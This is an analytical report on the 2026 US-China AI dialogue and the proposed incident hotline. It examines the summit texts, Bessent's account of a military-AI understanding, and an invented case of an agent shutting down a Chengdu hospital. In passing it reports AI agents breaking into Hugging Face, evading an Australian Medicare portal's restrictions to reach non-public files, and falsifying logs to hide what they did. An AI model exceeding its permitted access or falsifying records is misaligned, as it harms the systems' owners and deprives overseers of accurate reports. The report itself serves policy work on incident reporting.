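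Beijing was unlikely to accept talks on those terms. An issue of AI Safety in China on the new dialogue quoted a Chinese scholar who wanted both sides to share how they report incidents and evaluate models. She said China would not accept "being folded passively into" review systems that the United States had defined alone. She also wanted to limit the talks to high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and the use of AI in nuclear command.

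China announced a new AI dialogue with the United States after Trump's visit, according to the title of Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House issued a fact sheet on the visit that Sunday. An agency summary of it in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* covers Iran, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, farm exports and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The agency may have left AI out of its summary. If it did not, the White House thought the dialogue less worth publicizing than Beijing did.

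According to Geopolitechs, China saw the 2024 Geneva talks largely as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States, as it had once seen climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. China's view would give it good reason to announce a dialogue before the two sides had agreed what to discuss.

By May, though, officials had specific subjects in mind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thought China had a real incentive to support a possible protocol on AI "best practices" if it covered misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

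### From New York to the White House

According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue. Asia Times expected AI risks and intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Before the summit, China's cyberspace regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks", and a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI must apply equally to both countries' models.

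On Sunday 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade, despite its headline, and mentions in its last sentence that the teams also discussed AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

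In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios that Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents during that weekend's talks. So the negotiators probably settled much of the AI agreement before the presidents met.

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day visit. At the White House the next day, he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Trump had said before the meeting that AI would be a major topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". These positions left room for the two presidents to agree to talks, but would have made it hard to agree on any restrictions.

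### The September texts, line by line

The White House released its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. The table compares the AI items in the two lists. The American wording comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and from an item-by-item Chinese translation in Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* is the main source for the Chinese positions.

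| Item | White House | Chinese government | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the two countries "established" | A dialogue on AI, which the two countries agreed to launch | Who leads it, which agencies attend and how often they meet |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Discussing risks and benefits | Which risks come first |
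| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November | Place, rank of the participants, and whether a meeting of the presidents counts |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents | What counts as an incident and what each side must tell the other |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" | Whether China will use the term itself |

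The two governments agree on nearly everything of substance, partly because the AI agreement contains so little. Neither list, as these outlets describe it, commits anyone to test a model, share a result or delay a release. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In the American document, the AI agreement takes up a few lines alongside items on coal exports, fentanyl and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

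Both governments spoke of a "next" exchange or round, so they presumably counted the New York talks, or the discussions in May, as part of the dialogue. However, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as "inaugural". This difference makes it harder to judge whether the governments met their deadline, because neither had defined what counted as an exchange.

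The only clear disagreement is over the name of the technology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term super intelligence, and the White House presented this as an agreement between the leaders. China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version, Mint reported, and its Foreign Ministry said only that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus. The following Monday, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new body the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Officials can work together while using different names, but the episode is a reason for caution about other American statements on what Xi has agreed to.

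Guo also called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent wanted protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both subjects resemble items on the Chinese scholar's list of high-risk issues, though she said more about reciprocity.

### Bessent's November speech

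Bessent spoke about the dialogue again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries. According to Sputnik, he said that Trump had directed him to begin the dialogue and that its aims were to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them.

The speech went further than the September texts. The White House had promised an exchange of views, but Bessent now expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". In May he had spoken instead of spreading American practices to the rest of the world. The change brought him closer to what the Chinese scholar had asked for, although he may have only chosen more diplomatic words for an audience that favours contact with China.

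He said the governments "are establishing" the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet working almost seven weeks after the summit. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI and said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua kept the American term "super intelligence" for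 Trump's remarks but wrote "artificial intelligence" for Xi's, so Beijing was still respecting Washington's wording without adopting it.

Xinhua did not mention military AI. The claim that the presidents reached an understanding on it comes from Bessent, who made it on CNBC the next day, after returning from China. He called the understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

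Bessent described the understanding in at least two ways, one broader than the other. He first said, according to The Straits Times, that the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". That would include small decisions, such as which of several approaching drones a ship's defences should shoot down first. But he also said that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could follow that rule by having a general approve an attack and then letting software choose the targets.

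Both countries could easily accept the narrower version, since neither is likely to let software start a war. The broader version would affect weapons that many armed forces want, because defences against missiles and drones sometimes have to react faster than a person can. Bessent did not explain what "involved" means either. It could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that someone watches the system and can stop it.

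Bessent's account is plausible because Chinese officials have long called for human control of AI weapons. But Xi had spoken about human control of AI at the White House in September, in almost the same general terms that Xinhua reported from Shenzhen. The two published accounts don't show whether Bessent was describing a separate conversation about the military or reading a military commitment into Xi's broader statement.

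Shenzhen produced less in writing than the 2024 meeting in Lima, after which both governments included their agreement on nuclear weapons in their summaries. The White House summary added a sentence about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but Beijing has not published a matching text that would commit it to those terms.

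Neither government has published a way to enforce the understanding. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify in any case, because an outside observer cannot tell from an attack whether a person or a program ordered it.

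### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue held its own session in November. VOA reported that officials expected to hold the next round around or during the APEC summit, and Bessent had promised progress in Shenzhen. But as of 4 December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session, a list of participants or any results.

The two governments may have counted the presidents' meeting as the exchange they had promised. The Korea Times wrote in September that the November deadline appeared to refer to that meeting. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat with Trump at the start, so the official in charge of the American side of the dialogue was there. If that meeting was the promised exchange, AI was discussed in a session of about an hour that also covered Taiwan, trade, Iran and fentanyl.

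Officials may also have met privately. Secrecy would make sense if they discussed recent accidents, because companies and security agencies would object to publicity. But the governments had no such reason to hide that they had met, and Beijing in particular likes to show that agreements between the leaders are being carried out.

Beijing did publicise the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which the presidents had set up in the same series of summits. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the board had met by video on 13 November and that its agriculture working group would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The lack of a similar announcement about AI makes a full session less likely but does not rule out a short or informal one.

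The experts VOA interviewed had said that even an initial exchange in November about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show that the governments were serious. Nothing published about Shenzhen shows that officials held such an exchange.

The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. They may well discuss AI there, but no plan for a session of the SI Dialogue had become public by early December. Trade and chips are more likely to take up their time. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Xi's team had to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop the spread of American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than a month after the summit.

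### Accidents and stronger models

The best-known of the alarming AI incidents of 2026 came too late to have started the dialogue. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two months after Bessent said talks about guardrails were under way and Lee wrote about crisis communication.

The incident probably made the talks more urgent and the warning channel more attractive. An essay from Tsinghua CISS cites it as a reason sustained communication had become "even more vital". VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. That gave officials an example of an American system causing trouble in another country. By late September, a channel for AI incidents was easier to explain to the public than it would have been in May.

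The release of more capable models fits the timing better. Lee wrote that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had at least partly driven the interest in AI before the Beijing summit. Chinese officials at first suspected that Americans were exaggerating the model's abilities or wanted an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They later worried that American companies would keep powerful cyber tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed.

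Worry about Mythos helps explain why Bessent, a finance minister, took such an interest in AI safety. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix their weaknesses, and he expected models from Google and OpenAI to make similar leaps. Chinese companies had meanwhile begun to unveil products that they compared to Mythos, so Washington could no longer assume that only American companies would have such a model.

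But fear of powerful models can also lead a government to cut off contact, as Washington did in June when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued in DigiChina's forum that Washington should instead at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI, so that a major country isn't left out of shared efforts to protect critical infrastructure. That would meet Beijing's main concern, but it goes far beyond anything Washington has offered. Mythos gave both governments something to discuss, but it doesn't explain why they chose to talk to each other.

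### The truce and the two presidents

The trade truce helps explain that choice. When Trump went to Beijing in May, the governments had not agreed to extend the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argued that Xi wanted to prolong it, gain time and avoid new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue served those aims because it gave the leaders a result to announce and required little of either. In September they announced the dialogue and extended the truce by two months.

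The truce also determined who would negotiate on AI, because Bessent and He were already meeting about trade. Using the same officials was quick, but it tied the AI dialogue to the trade talks. If the truce collapses in January, they will be fighting over tariffs while they are supposed to be discussing AI.

However, a wish for good news does not explain why the governments chose AI or why they wanted a channel for incidents. They already had deals on aircraft, coal and soybeans to announce. They could instead have agreed to a dialogue on AI's economic benefits, which would have suited Trump's priorities better.

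The effect of the presidents' personal relationship is harder to assess. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting him at the airport. Bessent also credited Trump with ordering the dialogue, though a cabinet member has good reason to credit the president with a success. Trump's approval matters in Washington because an official who proposed talks with Beijing without it could be accused of weakness.

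But Xi also agreed to AI talks with Biden, with whom he had no such public friendship, and those talks took place. Good relations between presidents may speed up agreement without being necessary for it. Talks that rely on them are also uncertain, since Trump has only two years left in office.

Each side has also explained the talks in a way that flatters itself. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed partnerships with 28 other countries in Shanghai in July. Those partnerships cannot have prompted the request, because Bessent was already describing AI discussions in May. Bessent said that talks were possible because the United States was ahead, but this is no easier to prove, since the United States was also ahead in 2025 and held no such dialogue with China that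 year.

The dialogue most likely opened because Mythos gave the two governments a shared problem and the trade truce gave them regular occasions to discuss it. The summer's accidents then strengthened the case for an incident channel. This judgement rests on the order of events and the statements of a few officials and analysts, since neither government has published its internal discussions. The coming months may provide a better test. If the dialogue stops as soon as the truce does, it was mainly a product of the trade talks, but if officials keep meeting during a new tariff dispute, they probably see some value in the AI talks themselves.

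Unofficial talks have survived that kind of test before. Brookings (2026) says its own dialogue with Chinese experts has lasted because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Official talks are more vulnerable, as Beijing showed when it suspended the nuclear consultations in 2024.

### Is there room for more?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, and so far he has been right. In the following two months, the governments added only one publicly reported understanding, on military AI, and Bessent is the only source for it. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange testing practices, which would go beyond the September agreement, but neither has reported doing so.

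But two months is a short time, and slow progress could have other causes. The American side had few technical staff to send, and the dispute over the 16 November chip rule had begun only three days before the presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she expected no major breakthrough but that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation.

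McGuire's argument is strongest against limits on AI development, because these would affect the race that he thinks makes cooperation so difficult. It is weaker against working out the details of what the presidents have already announced, since officials could name a lead agency on each side, agree on a schedule and define what counts as an incident without weakening either country's position in AI.

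## Could a warning about an AI incident get from one capital to the other?

American officials wanted an emergency line for AI accidents long before the two governments announced their incident channel in September 2026. When they raised the danger of runaway AI at the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The escapes of 2026 made that position harder to defend.

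Officials might use the channel to warn of a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or to explain that one of their own country's systems had done something that could look like an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* gives these two uses, relaying a Reuters report. Three analysts told VOA what they thought should trigger a message:

- Paul Triolo, the specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
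- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or anything similarly critical, should quickly reach both leaders.

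Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff assigned to the work.

### An invented case

Chan's hospital is a good test of these requirements. In this invented case, an American laboratory is training an agent to answer questions about health spending. The agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it damages the system that stores test results and schedules operations. Surgeons have to cancel their work for the day. Nobody in the United States ordered this or knows about it yet.

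The story's opening resembles a real incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the restrictions on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

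### Who notices first

The hospital's staff would know within minutes that their systems had failed, but the records explaining why would be at the laboratory, which might not look at them for weeks. OpenAI found the Australian intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing older training and testing after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account. The Australian government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

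OpenAI was quicker to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face, doing so before the end of that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The laboratory in the invented case would probably also find out fairly quickly, because a closed hospital attracts more attention than a few copied files. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, as VOA notes. A laboratory that relied on such logs could assure Washington in good faith that its agent had done nothing.

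Meanwhile, investigators in Chengdu might trace the intrusion to American servers. The first message on the channel could then be a question from Beijing rather than a warning from Washington, and the American official who received it might know less than the person asking.

### Telling the government

The laboratory would next have to tell someone in Washington. In the Australian case the company went straight to the affected country, which is an American ally, and the news still travelled slowly:

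- **18 June:** the agent gains access to the portal.
- **Mid-August:** OpenAI discovers the activity.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal.
- **11 September:** someone at the agency reads the email.
- **15 September:** the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security.
- **22 September:** the agency first contacts OpenAI for details.

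OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government: about eight weeks to find the problem and almost four more to send the email. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to provide a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government then lost several more days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

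A company whose agent had stopped surgery would have much stronger reasons to call quickly, so 84 days is a poor forecast for the hospital case. The company's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible until it knew the cause.

The law would do little to speed up a warning. The table compares the main reporting rules, with the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers as a reference point. The code's deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

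| Rules | Who reports, and how fast | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No general duty on AI developers; the October 2026 guidance asks them to notify the government | The laboratory could lawfully wait |
| California, since January 2026 | Large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Would probably apply only if patients were hurt or in danger, and the report need not go to Washington |
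| China, since November 2025 | Network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | The hospital would have to report within hours |
| EU code of practice | Signatories report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European authorities would receive the report, not American or Chinese ones |

China's deadlines are far shorter, but they suit the victim of a cyberattack better than the company whose software caused it. If a Chinese AI agent disabled an American hospital, the developer might not have to report the damage, since the network was abroad. China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research by Karson and Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy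 (IAPS), an American think tank. The preview still describes incident reporting as "underdeveloped" in both countries.

In the invented case, Beijing could hear from the hospital the same morning, while Washington might wait days to hear from the laboratory. That possible delay is the weakest point in the chain, and Washington could fix it without Beijing's agreement. American developers already exchange information about threats and weaknesses through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to NIST's *Information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks*.

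Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a partial remedy in October. Her plan for mandatory AI safeguards calls for a hotline to Beijing and the reporting of serious failures, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Her party's victory in the midterm elections makes the plan more likely to pass, although Trump could veto it.

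Congress would also have to decide what companies must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include both events that caused harm and events that could have. If Congress adopted that definition, a company would have to report an agent that entered the hospital's network and left without damaging anything. The government would then have a chance to act before another agent caused harm.

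### Is one hospital enough?

Suppose the laboratory calls the Commerce Department that evening. No office in Washington is clearly responsible for deciding whether to tell Beijing. The US center has people who could interpret the laboratory's logs but no authority to speak for the government. Bessent's Treasury has that authority but lacks people who could interpret the logs.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with the center's technical support. In China, the Foreign Ministry could do the same with help from the Cyberspace Administration. State is a sensible choice because it already runs the American end of a nuclear notification line to Moscow. But neither government has said who would answer messages on the channel.

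The decision would also depend on which threshold the governments had adopted. Under Triolo's, American officials would send a message as soon as they learned that the agent had entered the hospital's network. Under Chan's, they would wait for serious harm, such as the hospital's closure. Karson and Koh set a higher threshold, defining an incident as an event that endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". Closing one hospital might not meet that definition, though closing ten probably would. The Australian intrusion would meet only Triolo's threshold.

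A high threshold for using the channel keeps out trivial messages, but it delays the first warning until people are already at risk. Officials also rarely use the channel, so they may not know how to when they need it. A low threshold for brief, routine notices, with a higher one for waking senior officials, would do much to avoid both problems. Karson and Koh likewise want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel working.

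The governments would also have to agree on which events count as AI incidents. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or even a market crash.

### What the message would reveal

The hospital's engineers would want to know how the agent got in, which internet addresses it was using and how to shut it out. American intelligence officers might object to describing the flaw it had exploited, especially if they were using the same flaw themselves. The laboratory might not want to explain how its agent worked. Officials could spend hours arguing over what to disclose while the agent was still active.

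Agreeing on a short form beforehand would save the two governments time. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Al-Sayed (2026) points to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff exchange brief, standard notices around the clock. For the hospital, a form might ask what the system did and when, whether it was still running, and whom to call, none of which would reveal how to build or break anything.

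The form should also let officials admit they do not yet know the cause. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. The third message is valuable because a government could send it within an hour. Australia waited almost four weeks for OpenAI to be ready with a fuller account.

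### Lines that nobody answered

Someone in Beijing would then have to respond, and earlier crisis lines have a discouraging record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate telephone link between the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice. China left that link dormant, without formally suspending it, during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

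The first two failures are more worrying for the hospital case. Both times, Chinese citizens had died and Washington was offering an explanation that Beijing had reason to doubt. In 1999, Washington said the bombing had been a mistake. A Chinese official who took such a call before the leadership had settled its position could appear to accept the American account.

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel because political disputes easily disrupt military contacts. Jiang's military line would be more useful if an AI system had interfered with weapons or command networks, but it would be poorly suited to discussing an incident at a hospital. Civilian control may help, but it doesn't guarantee an answer, since the unanswered calls in 1999 and 2001 were made on a political hotline, not the defence link.

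Regular meetings could make an answer more likely. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum where officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow, and if both sides find them useful. But Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings too after Pelosi's visit.

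The American and Chinese staff would also need enough technical knowledge to understand each other. The Geneva talks stalled partly because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical ones, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Staff who had met several times could at least call someone they knew. The presidents also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so the older lines may improve too.

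### Accident or attack?

Suppose a Chinese official does answer, and hears that an American company's agent shut down the hospital by accident. He has no particular reason to believe it, because an American spy agency testing an attack on Chinese hospitals could use the same excuse. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

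If a Chinese laboratory's AI caused an accident in an American hospital, Beijing would find it even harder to explain, because Washington has repeatedly accused China of placing hackers inside American infrastructure.

But the recipient can check some of the message. If the Americans say that the laboratory will shut down the agent at 21:00, and the intrusion stops at 21:00, the Chinese know that the sender controls the system and is using that control to end the damage. They can as easily compare a list of the agent's addresses with the hospital's records. Neither check proves that the intrusion began as an accident, but an attacker would not normally give the victim the means to stop an attack. A warning is also more persuasive if it arrives before the Chinese have traced the intrusion than an admission would be afterwards.

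The US–Soviet hotline let one capital explain its military movements to the other at least once. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft and, once they had the message, could check whether their movements fitted the explanation.

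Al-Sayed points out that American and Soviet officials used the nuclear lines to report on forces their own governments controlled. Johnson, for example, knew where his aircraft were going. In an AI incident, the company knows what happened, and its government may be learning about it from the company for the first time. An American official explaining the hospital incident would be repeating what the laboratory had told him.

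In the hospital case, a failed warning would be more likely to lead to public accusations and sanctions than to war. The danger would be much greater if an agent entered a network that also served nuclear forces. The American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* say that an AI system that interfered with nuclear command could leave leaders with minutes to decide whether they were under attack. They also worry that one country's automated defences might respond to an intrusion by themselves, and that the other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A message written by people could easily arrive too late to stop that, which is why Sisson and Jiang also want firm rules about what AI systems may do without human approval.

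### What low trust still allows

A channel of this kind requires little of governments that distrust each other. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other.

A phone line for warnings about AI incidents is easier for both capitals to accept than a limit on AI development. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A phone line would not limit any capability. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has warned that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He would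 have more reason to object to joint rules for AI companies than to an exchange of warnings.

Even a recipient who doubts a warning can use it. Chinese investigators who suspected an attack would still block the addresses on the list, and would have a second explanation to test before advising their leaders. If several minor warnings had proved accurate, they would have more reason to trust a serious one. That record would develop only if both governments used the channel to report small incidents, including embarrassing ones.

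Regular use would create a new risk, however. If Beijing came to expect a notice after each accident, it might take silence as a sign that an incident was deliberate, even if the American laboratory had not yet checked its logs. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that either may ask a question at any time, and that "we do not know yet" is an acceptable answer.

Governments would also have to protect what they learned. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. If Beijing used an American company's admission in propaganda, or Washington used a Chinese warning to justify new sanctions, companies in both countries would have a reason to report less to their own governments.
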